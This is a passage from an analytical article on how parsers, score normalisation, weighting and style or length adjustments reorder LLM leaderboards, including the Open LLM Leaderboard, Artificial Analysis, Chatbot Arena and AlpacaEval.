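Suppose model P solves 60% of the problems and model Q solves 40%, but the old parser can read only half of P's correct solutions and 90% of Q's. P then scores 30% and Q scores 36%. With a parser that reads every solution, P leads 60% to 40%.

A model's score is multiplied by the share of its answers that the parser can read, so this share changes the slope in the earlier equation. If the parser can read half the answers, a model that solves 60% of the problems loses 30 points, and one that solves 20% loses 10. Strong models whose answers the parser often couldn't read therefore had the most to gain from the repair, which fits the large changes in rank at the top of the MATH table.

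Hugging Face's ratios give a rough estimate of the share of correct answers the old parser could read. If Math-Verify recognises nearly every correct answer, including all those the old parser accepted, a score that more than doubles means the old parser had read fewer than half of the correct solutions. For DeepSeek, whose scores almost tripled, it had read little more than a third. These are averages over many models, and the ratios alone don't show how many points a family gained, since a score that triples could have risen from 5 to 15 or from 20 to 60.

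The way developers train models explains the family pattern. DeepSeek models typically put their final answers in `\boxed{}`, and the old parser couldn't extract them. If a developer's training data present maths answers in one format, all of its chat models are likely to learn it, and so may models that other people fine-tune from them. Five examples in a prompt may not be enough to override that format.

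However, a model's family is only a rough guide to whether the parser can read its answers. In October 2024, ChuckMcSneed pointed out in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that the chat model scored much lower on MATH than its base model. Both are Qwen models, but they differ in instruction tuning. Hugging Face's staff also reported the problem in Llama 3.2 and in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models, which got 0 for most answers. A comparison of base models alone might have shown little difference between Qwen and Llama in how often the parser could read their answers.

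### Was the format part of the test?

Hugging Face had defended the old rule before it changed the checker. In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked for a correction in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, arguing that real users care whether the answer is right. The staff replied that good models should be able to follow the format shown in the examples, which matters in practice when, for instance, a user wants data in a particular layout. They added that a low score would expose models so tied to one format that they are useless for some tasks.

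SandInTheDunes believed that Hugging Face had already corrected a Llama 3.1 model's score and asked it to do the same for Qwen, saying Qwen would then be first "with big lead". The staff denied correcting the Llama score. The February rescoring with the new checker did not put a new model in first place overall, but the set of models being ranked had changed by then, so this doesn't show which model would have led in September.

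The staff gave ChuckMcSneed a more precise defence, saying that the test was meant to assess both mathematical ability and in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. They thought models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 had lost some of their in-context learning ability because their developers had "instruction-tuned too much". They conceded that the approach had limitations and said they were considering a looser format.

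The defence has some merit. Every model saw the same five examples, and programs that receive a model's output often need it in a fixed format. A model that doesn't follow the format of five consistent examples has failed to do something a user might want.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to count formatting failures in a maths score. The leaderboard already had a separate test, IFEval, of whether a model follows explicit instructions about how to write its answer, so a model that kept to its own format could lose points on both. A score of 10% on MATH could come from a model that was weak at maths but followed the requested format, or from one that was strong at maths but didn't, and readers of the table could not tell which. Reporting the share of answers in the requested format alongside the share of correct answers would have kept the two abilities separate.

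The leaderboard also didn't reward pattern-following consistently. On DROP, a model lost points because it followed the examples so well that it began writing the next one. A model could follow the MATH examples exactly and still lose the point because SymPy misread an equation. These losses don't measure in-context learning, and the staff's argument can't justify them.

Math-Verify makes the score a closer measure of mathematical ability, though its rules involve some judgement calls. It accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which a strict examiner might refuse, and it reads "100%" as 1. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) argues that symbolic comparison in general fails to cover the many ways models write mathematics, and proposes using a language model as the judge. That would recognise more forms of a correct answer but introduce the judge's own errors.

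## Rescaling and averaging scores from several benchmarks

A leaderboard with several benchmarks has to combine the scores into one number, and how it combines them can change the models' ranking even if the harness graded every answer correctly. The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard averaged raw percentages, as Hugging Face told Abulaphia in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* The second version, which opened in June 2024, rescales the scores before averaging them.

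### How the rescaling works

Guessing earns points on some tests and not on others. A model that guesses on GPQA, which has four options per question, scores about 25%. On MATH, where the model has to write out the answer, guessing earns almost nothing, so a score of 25% there is a real achievement. The leaderboard therefore converts each score with this formula:

normalised score = 100 × (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

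The baseline is the average score that guessing would produce. In Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, for example, a GPQA score of 60% becomes 46.7, and any score below the baseline becomes 0. MATH and IFEval have a baseline of 0, so their scores stay the same.

Subtracting the baseline lowers every score above it by the same amount, so the gaps between those models stay the same. The division then multiplies gaps on GPQA by 100/75, or 1.33, and leaves gaps on MATH unchanged. The rescaling therefore gives GPQA more weight in the average, as Hugging Face acknowledged when it introduced the method.

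Here are two invented models whose order depends on it:

| Model | GPQA, raw | MATH | Raw average | GPQA, normalised | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| B | 30 | 31 | 30.5 | 6.7 | 18.8 |

B leads on the raw average because its 11-point lead on MATH is larger than A's 10-point lead on GPQA. The formula increases A's GPQA lead to 13.3 points, which puts A ahead. Weighting the raw scores 57% for GPQA and 43% for MATH would produce the same ranking as the formula.

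The leaderboard averages scores from six tests. The last column below gives the highest normalised score that any model reached in the results table Hugging Face released.

| Test | Baseline | Gaps multiplied by | Highest normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0 | 1.00 | 90.0 |
| MATH, hardest level | 0 | 1.00 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 1.11 | 70.0 |
| GPQA | 25 | 1.33 | 29.4 |
| MuSR | 20, 33 or 50, by subtask | 1.25, 1.50 or 2.00 | 38.7 |
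| BIG-bench Hard | Varies by task | Varies by task | 76.7 |

The formula gives the six tests unequal influence. Normalised GPQA scores run from 0 to 29.4 and IFEval scores from 0 to 90, so two models can still differ by far more on IFEval. Dividing each score by the spread of all the models' scores on that test would even this out, but a model's score would then depend on which other models people had submitted.

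### Hugging Face's example and the cut at zero

Hugging Face illustrated the rescaling with two models and two tests, one with written answers and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 on the written test and 52 on the two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 40, so A leads on raw averages, 26 to 25. Hugging Face says that the normalised scores on the two-option test are 0 for A and around 1 for B, but its formula gives 4 for A and −20 for B, which becomes 0 because negative scores are set to 0.

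| | A's average | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 26 | 25 | A |
| Normalised, without the cut | 2 | −5 | A |
| Normalised, with the cut | 2 | 5 | B |

B does end up ahead, as Hugging Face says, but only because of the cut. The new weights alone would have increased A's lead, since they double its 12-point advantage on the two-option test.

The argument for cutting off scores below chance is that a model scoring 40% on a two-option test just guessed unluckily and is no worse than one scoring 52%. Whether this holds depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions, guessing has a standard error of 5 points, so 40% is unlucky but possible. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points, and 40% would point to a systematic cause that the cut hides, such as a prompt that steers the model towards wrong answers.

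Raising below-chance scores to zero also gives models that guess slightly more than zero on average, because lucky scores above chance still count. On 250 two-option questions, such models would average about 2.5 normalised points.

### A real pair that changes order

The released results include raw and normalised scores for each test, so anyone can compute both averages. The order of one pair, Yi-34B and Test_StealthThinker, depends on which average is used. Yi-34B is a base model from 01-ai, and Test_StealthThinker is a user-uploaded Qwen-type model with about 3 billion parameters. The harness tested both without a chat template.

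| Test | Yi-34B, raw | StealthThinker, raw | Yi's lead, raw | Yi's lead, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 30.5 | 42.2 | −11.7 | −11.7 |
| MATH | 5.1 | 17.9 | −12.8 | −12.8 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 54.6 | 46.5 | +8.1 | +10.2 |
| GPQA | 36.7 | 29.6 | +7.0 | +9.4 |
| MuSR | 41.2 | 42.8 | −1.6 | −2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.1 | 36.0 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| Average | 35.4 | 35.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

Rescaling helps Yi-34B because it widens the gaps on the four multiple-choice tests, three of which Yi-34B leads, and doesn't change them on the two tests with a baseline of 0, where StealthThinker leads. Yi-34B would move ahead even without the cut at zero, because rescaling only GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where both models score well above the baseline, is enough.

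Rescaling alone caused the swap, because both averages use the same scores. But neither order is likely to be reliable. GPQA scores in the table come in steps of 1/1,192, which implies 1,192 questions, and MATH has 1,324. If we treat the models as independent, noise from these two tests alone makes the standard error of the gap between the averages about 0.4 points before rescaling and 0.5 after. The raw lead is only slightly larger than its standard error and the normalised lead is smaller, so neither is statistically significant.

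Rescaling can also erase a larger lead. Qwen2.5-7B-test-novelist leads PHI-4-Hindi 40.6 to 38.8 on raw averages but trails it 27.2 to 27.5 on normalised averages. PHI-4-Hindi scored only 0.8% on IFEval, against 53.5% for the Qwen model, but was ahead on all four multiple-choice tests.

### Choices that the formula leaves open

A test whose subtasks have different numbers of answer options needs a separate baseline for each. MuSR consists of long word problems of three kinds: murder mysteries with two options, object placement with five and team allocation with three. The leaderboard normalises each subtask separately and then averages the three results, so a model's raw total is not enough to calculate its normalised MuSR score. Ilyasch2 raised this difficulty in *Raw results to normalized results*.

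Suppose P scores 70, 40 and 60 on the three subtasks, and Q scores 60, 50 and 60. Both have a raw average of 56.7. After normalisation, P's scores are 40, 25 and 40, averaging 35.0, and Q's are 20, 37.5 and 40, averaging 32.5. P then has the higher average because its 10-point lead on the murder mysteries counts for 1.6 times as much as Q's 10-point lead on object placement.

The random-guessing baseline can be wrong. ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of MMLU-Pro questions have three to nine options instead of ten. Hugging Face agreed, but its released results, which run to March 2025, still use a baseline of 10%. Guessing would earn between 10.2% and 14%, depending on how many options those questions have. The effect on rankings is small, because a higher baseline lowers the rescaled score of every model above it, and rescaling would multiply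 the gaps between those models by at most 1.16 instead of 1.11.

How a test pools its results matters too. schnell18, in *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, tried to recalculate the scores of Llama-2-7B and got different values on four of the six tests:

| Test | Published | schnell18's result | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.19 | 18.48 | The leaderboard averages two measures of accuracy |
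| MATH | 1.21 | 1.33 | schnell18 averaged the subjects equally |
| GPQA | 2.24 | 1.84 | schnell18 averaged the subsets equally |
| MMLU-Pro | 9.57 | 18.61 | schnell18 used a baseline of 0 |

Another user found that the IFEval scores didn't match because the published score, 25.19%, is the average of two measures. The first is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction (18.48%), and the second is the share of individual instructions it followed (31.89%). The other explanations follow from the arithmetic. For instance, 16 right answers out of 1,324 is 1.21%, the published MATH score, so that score counts every problem equally. The choice of IFEval measure affects the overall average most, since using only the first would lower this model's average by 1.1 points.

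### The benchmarks changed at the same time

In the same update, Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks of the old leaderboard. Models had come close to human scores on several of them, and some models had probably seen test questions in training. Hugging Face also updated the evaluation harness, corrected stop signals and added chat templates.

According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the new version, some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places. That figure compares the whole old leaderboard with the whole new one, so it doesn't measure the effect of the rescaling alone. Most of the movement also isn't a rank reversal in the strict sense, because the test questions changed.

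New questions could easily have affected the averages much more than rescaling did. Hugging Face found models that had scored high on GSM8K but were close to 0 on the new maths test. A 60-point drop on one test lowers a model's average by 10 points, while rescaling changed the gap between the averages by 0.8 and 2.2 points in the two pairs above. Even so, five of the old leaderboard's top ten models kept fairly stable positions, including Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which came first and second on the new leaderboard with 43.0 and 36.7.

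The new tests and the new formula may also have had opposing effects on the rankings. Hugging Face noted that IFEval favours chat models, so adding it helped them against base models. Rescaling reduces this advantage because it stretches score gaps on multiple-choice tests and leaves those on IFEval unchanged. In the Yi-34B pair, rescaling helped the base model.

Comparing old and new figures also requires care with units. Hugging Face wrote that Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 15 points lower than its base version on GPQA, at 4.9 against 19.7. These scores are normalised, and the raw percentages are 28.7 and 39.8, a difference of 11 points.

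### Why a common rescaling is not a family effect

Every model's scores go through the same formula, so two models with equal raw scores on every test and subtask get equal normalised scores, whichever family they belong to. In the earlier equation, the formula changes the intercepts and slopes on each test in the same way for all families, so it cannot make a question easier for one family than for another at equal ability.

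Models from the same family can still rise or fall together if families have different strengths. If a developer trains all its models heavily on maths, they would lose ground when the multiple-choice tests gain weight, because their lead on MATH would count for relatively less. This would happen even though their maths scores were just as accurate as before.

Models from one family can swap places for the same reason. The user AGI-0 uploaded two Llama 3.1 8B models, Artificium and smartllama. Artificium leads by 34.2 to 34.0 on raw averages but trails by 19.5 to 20.4 on normalised ones. It is 17 points ahead on IFEval, and normalisation reduced the relative weight of that lead. The lead may exist because the harness used a chat template only for Artificium.

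Rescaling can enlarge an effect that an evaluation already has on one family of models. Suppose a badly chosen prompt lowers one family's GPQA scores by 12 points. The family's six-test average then falls by 2 points on the raw scale and by 2.7 on the normalised scale, as long as its models stay above the baseline.

### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

Artificial Analysis often changes its Intelligence Index, and in summer 2026 it changed the graders, weights and tests within about three months. The table compares the weights of version 4.1, published in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), with those of version 4.3 in September.

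| Component | What it tests | Version 4.1 (%) | Version 4.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work through a computer terminal | 16 | 10, with new tasks |
| τ³-Banking | Conversations as a banking agent | 14 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 12 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and avoiding false answers | 12 | 15 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8 | 10 |
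| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 6 | – |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 |
| CritPt | Physics | 6 | 10 |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | – | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | – | 10 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating business software | – | 5 |

Forty percent of version 4.3 consists of tests or task sets that were not in version 4.1, including the new Terminal-Bench tasks, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 in August and 51 on version 4.3, but the drop is not evidence that the model got worse.

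Version 4.1.1 of the index comes closest to changing only the scoring. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience with a single newer one, and updated the tasks and grader of τ³-Banking. Artificial Analysis reported that the ranking stayed largely the same. Most models moved by less than a point on the index, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, enough to pass a rival that had been nearly 2 points ahead. That gain could have come from the new grading model or from the changes to the banking test, and a single model's gain is not evidence of a family effect.

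A larger change reportedly affected Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On version 4.1.1, Muse Spark 1.3 reportedly led Astra by 62 to 61. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis scores Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 48. The company's announcements of versions 4.1.1, 4.2 and 4.3 don't include a version 4.1.1 score for either Astra or Muse Spark 1.3, so the earlier order is unconfirmed.

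The settings behind the 62 and the 61 are also unconfirmed. These models can spend more or less effort on an answer, and Artificial Analysis later scored Astra at 57 on its highest setting, 55 on "high", 52 on "medium" and 43 on "low", so a one-point lead means little unless both models ran at comparable settings. The version 4.3 scores for Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 are both for the setting called "max", but two developers' "max" settings may not use the same amount of computation. Fable 5.1's score is for "max with fallback", so a second model may have supplied some of its answers.

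If the earlier scores are right and the settings match, Astra went from 1 point behind Muse Spark 1.3 to 5 points ahead. The new tests could account for part of that change. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis lists Astra first with 33.2% and Fable 5.1 third with 26.2%. If Muse Spark 1.3 ranked below Fable 5.1, Astra beat it by at least 7 percentage points on this test, which adds at least 0.7 points to Astra's lead on the index.

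Artificial Analysis also rescales the AA-Briefcase score, an Elo rating that rises when a model's work wins comparisons with other models' work. It subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. This turns Astra's lead of about 85 Elo over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, into 4.3 points out of 100 on the test and 0.6 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled both figures with the published weight still at 15%.

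The order of Astra and Fable 5.1 depends just as much on the weights. Fable 5.1 is stronger on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while Astra is stronger on Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 5.0, which dropped SciCode, halved the weight of GDP.pdf to 5% and added three tests that together make up 40% of the index.

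## Adjusting preference votes for writing style

Unlike most of the tests described so far, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and then Arena) has no set of correct answers. A user types any request, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the user votes for the better answer. The votes reflect whatever users like, including writing style. In August 2024 the site's operators published a second ranking that adjusts for style. Both rankings used the same votes, so any two models that swapped places did so because the scoring rule changed.

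### From votes to strengths

The Arena uses a Bradley–Terry model, a regression that turns wins and losses between pairs of models into one strength, β, per model. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If A wins 60% of its votes against B, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap in strength is ln 1.5, or 0.41. If B beats C just as often, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance. The Arena can therefore rank two models that users have never compared directly.

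Real votes don't fit together this neatly, so a logistic regression looks for the strengths that fit them best. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that ran the Arena, sets out the regression. For each vote i, X_i is a list with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. Y_i is 1 if the left model wins and 0 otherwise. The estimated strengths are

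β̂ = the β that minimises (1/n) × Σ loss(σ(X_i · β), Y_i)

where n is the number of votes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to the actual result, so a confident wrong prediction costs most. LMSYS also reweights the votes, because some models appear more often than others.

The leaderboard shows the strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of β is therefore about 174 points, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the votes.

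### Adding style to the regression

The adjusted version takes four features of the answers into account: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Models produce this formatting with Markdown, a simple notation that the site displays as formatted text. The regression becomes

β̂, γ̂ = the β and γ that minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(σ(X_i · β + Z_i · γ), Y_i)

Z_i contains the differences in style between the two answers in vote i, and γ has one coefficient per feature, which all models share. The length feature is

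(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then normalises, presumably by dividing it by its standard deviation. Using the sum of the lengths makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The three formatting features follow the same formula.

The new β is meant to show how strong a model would be if both answers always had the same length and formatting. These are the style coefficients:

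| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes all four features, one unit of extra length raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong model from 50% to 56%. That is equivalent to about 43 points on the leaderboard, compared with about 5 for one unit of extra lists. The formatting coefficients are larger when the regression leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so the coefficients then partly measure the effect of length.

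### How a 10-point lead can disappear

Suppose models P and Q have met many times, and P leads by 10 points. P's answers are usually longer. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the length difference take only two values, each in half of the votes:

| | P's answer longer | P's answer shorter | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised length difference | +1.23 | −0.77 | +0.23 on average |
| Votes won by P | 57.6% | 45.2% | 51.4% |
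| Logarithm of the odds | +0.306 | −0.192 | +0.058 |

Between the two halves, the length difference changes by 2 units and the log-odds by 0.498, so each unit of length adds 0.249 to the log-odds. At equal length, the log-odds would be 0.306 − 0.249 × 1.23, which is 0. P and Q would then each win half of the votes, so the whole 10-point lead came from length. The average length difference behind that lead is small, about 535 tokens against 465 if the raw feature has a standard deviation of 0.3.

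The calculation works only because the length difference varies from vote to vote. If P's answer were always 0.23 units longer, the votes would show only that P wins 51.4% of the time. They would fit equally well whether P was 10 points stronger and length had no effect, or the models were equally strong and length had an effect of 0.249 per unit.

If each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, adding more models would hardly help the regression separate the effect of length from differences in model strength. The length feature is roughly half the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' lengths. With fixed lengths, that would be a difference between two fixed numbers, one for each model, just like the difference in strengths.

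### Which models moved in August 2024

The table gives ranks from LMSYS's results. The "hard prompts" column uses only votes on more demanding requests.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 → 4 |
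| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 → 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 → 7 |

LMSYS writes that Llama-3.1-405B and the two Claude models rise substantially, but in its table Llama stays sixth overall and gains only one place on hard prompts. Llama rises to fourth overall only when the regression adjusts for formatting alone.

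Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that models can share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap. Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a small change in score can move a model several places. GPT-4o-mini went from ten places ahead of Claude 3 Opus to one place behind, which is better described as a lead that became a tie. Grok-2-mini's reversal is more convincing because it went from ten places ahead of Opus to eight behind. LMSYS's tables give ranks without scores, so they don't show how large the leads were.

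The regression adjusts for the style of each answer and doesn't take the developer into account, so models from one developer move together only if they write in similar styles. Both Claude models in the table rose and both Grok models fell, but OpenAI's models moved in different directions. GPT-4o-mini led GPT-4 Turbo by five places before the adjustment and trailed it by two afterwards.

Opus's rank also depended on which style features the regression included. Adjusting for length alone moved it up two places and adjusting for formatting alone moved it up eight, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. Opus's answers were probably not much shorter than its rivals' but had much less formatting. When the regression leaves out length, it overstates the effect of formatting and so gives too large a boost to models that use little of it. Adjusting for both put Opus tenth.

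### Tone, emoji and the default ranking

In April 2025 the Arena team extended the adjustment to tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, counted the emoji in each answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Adding these features to the regression gave the following coefficients:

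| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |

Users preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones, but tone mattered much less than length, and emoji hardly mattered. Chen and colleagues report that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell after the adjustment, while Claude 3.7 rose.

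Chen and colleagues also compared the tones without adjusting for anything else. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. They suspect the last result comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh reply. These raw rates also mix tone with model strength, because better models may also write more cheerfully.

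On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that its new leaderboard for models with web search would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control, because style had different effects there than in normal chat. This suggests that style control was already the default on the main leaderboards.

In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. It had begun to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and found two biases in the votes from these comparisons. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrects the second bias with a single coefficient for all companies, and its announcement doesn't give the size of the effect.

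### The same adjustment at Scale AI

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard built into a chat application. While a user is talking to one model, the application sometimes offers a comparison with a second, hiding both names. The regression includes a term for whether a model was already in use and three style features: the differences in token count, Markdown formatting and loading time. Scale AI describes the length feature as a plain difference in tokens, so unlike on the Arena, 520 tokens against 500 counts the same as 40 against 20.

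Length had a strong effect in the raw votes. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The adjustment changed the ranks as follows:

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
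| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

On Scale's leaderboard, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Before the adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place and GPT-5 Chat was second, so Gemini's interval must have been entirely above GPT-5 Chat's. After the adjustment, GPT-5 Chat scores 1,113 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,060, with intervals that extend less than 10 points on either side. The gap between the two models was therefore larger than the sampling noise both before and after the adjustment.

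Both Gemini models fell because they share a tendency to write long answers, the longest on the leaderboard by Scale's count. The two versions of Claude Opus 4, however, tied for sixth before the adjustment and ranked third and eighth after it, even though they are the same language model and differ only in whether they use extended thinking.

Oddly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that users may associate a long wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that something outside the regression could explain the pattern. Thinking did help on difficult requests, so part of the apparent preference for waiting may be a preference for better answers. If so, the adjustment takes away points that the thinking models earned. The formatting adjustment, by contrast, gives points back to o3, whose interface often returned plain text.

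### What the adjustment assumes

Length can be part of what makes an answer good. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare result and often more useful. If steps that users needed accounted for half of P's 10-point advantage from length, a fair adjustment would leave P 5 points ahead of Q, but the regression removes all 10.

The data can't show how much of the length effect comes from substance, because nobody assigned answer lengths at random and longer answers may contain more substance. Comparing answers to the same request helps, since a hard question that calls for a long answer tends to lengthen both and so has less effect on the difference between them.

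Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who developed the adjustment, concede both points in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the same post on Arena's own site. They call their analysis observational and say that length and quality may be correlated in ways the regression doesn't capture. Their example is a reasoning question, where showing the reasoning makes an answer both longer and better. They present style control as a first step and plan randomised trials of length and formatting. Such a trial could show users a short or a long version of the same model's answer, chosen at random. The April 2025 post on tone still described its results as observational.

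Li and colleagues also acknowledge that what counts as a confounder depends partly on interpretation. Someone who wants to know which model users enjoy most has no reason to adjust for style, because clear formatting is part of what users enjoy. The adjusted ranking instead estimates which model would win if both wrote in the same style.

Less obviously, the regression also assumes that extra length affects votes equally for every model and family, because it has only one length coefficient. This assumption is a form of measurement invariance, and it may not hold. Suppose P's extra text is mostly padding that users recognize as padding, so that P's true length coefficient is only 0.10 instead of 0.249. Length then accounts for 4 points of P's lead, but the regression still removes 10. The adjusted table shows a tie, although P would lead by 6 points at equal length. If one developer's models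 tend to pad their answers and another's tend to add useful detail, the error would vary by model family.

Arena's exception for web search is some evidence that style coefficients vary by task, but it doesn't show whether they vary by model. A regression with a separate length coefficient for each model would drop the assumption that all models share one. A leaderboard that uses a language model as the judge had tried this before Arena introduced style control.

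### AlpacaEval and the length of answers

AlpacaEval replaces the human voters with a judge model. The tested model answers 805 fixed instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also generated by GPT-4 Turbo. The score, called the win rate, is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

The judge favoured long answers so strongly that developers could raise a model's score by asking it for them. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates, in per cent, for two of them.

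| Model | Scoring | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Under the original scoring, GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers beat its standard ones 64% of the time. Claude 2.1's detailed answers also scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo's concise ones, 24.4% to 22.9%. With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers scored higher than Claude 2.1's detailed ones, 41.9% to 30.3%.

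The correction by Dubois and colleagues is a logistic regression with three terms:

P(judge prefers model m) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the strength of m relative to the baseline. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others, and that this affects models differently. The length term is

φ_m × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

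The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length adds less to the effect. One standard deviation of extra length produces 0.76 of the maximum effect, and two produce 0.96. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero for every instruction and average the predicted probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

Each model has its own length coefficient, φ_m, so the regression can reflect a judge that rewards length more in one model's answers than in another's. However, each coefficient has to be estimated from one model's 805 comparisons, and that model's developer can manipulate it.

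Dubois and colleagues tested an attack on this weak point. They took GPT-4's answers and cut each one to a few characters, unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about equally long. In the resulting data, the model lost whenever its answer was short and won whenever the lengths matched, so the regression predicted that it would do very well at equal length. The manipulated answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ_m reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. In this extreme case, length carries substance, and even the penalised regression wrongly adjusts for it.

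### How length control reordered AlpacaEval

On the 19 March 2024 leaderboard, length control moved some models by up to 20 places. The table shows each model's average answer length as a percentage of the baseline's.

| Model | Length | Win rate, original | Win rate, length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 66 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
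| Claude 3 Opus | 68 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 76 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral | 128 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 123 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 87 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

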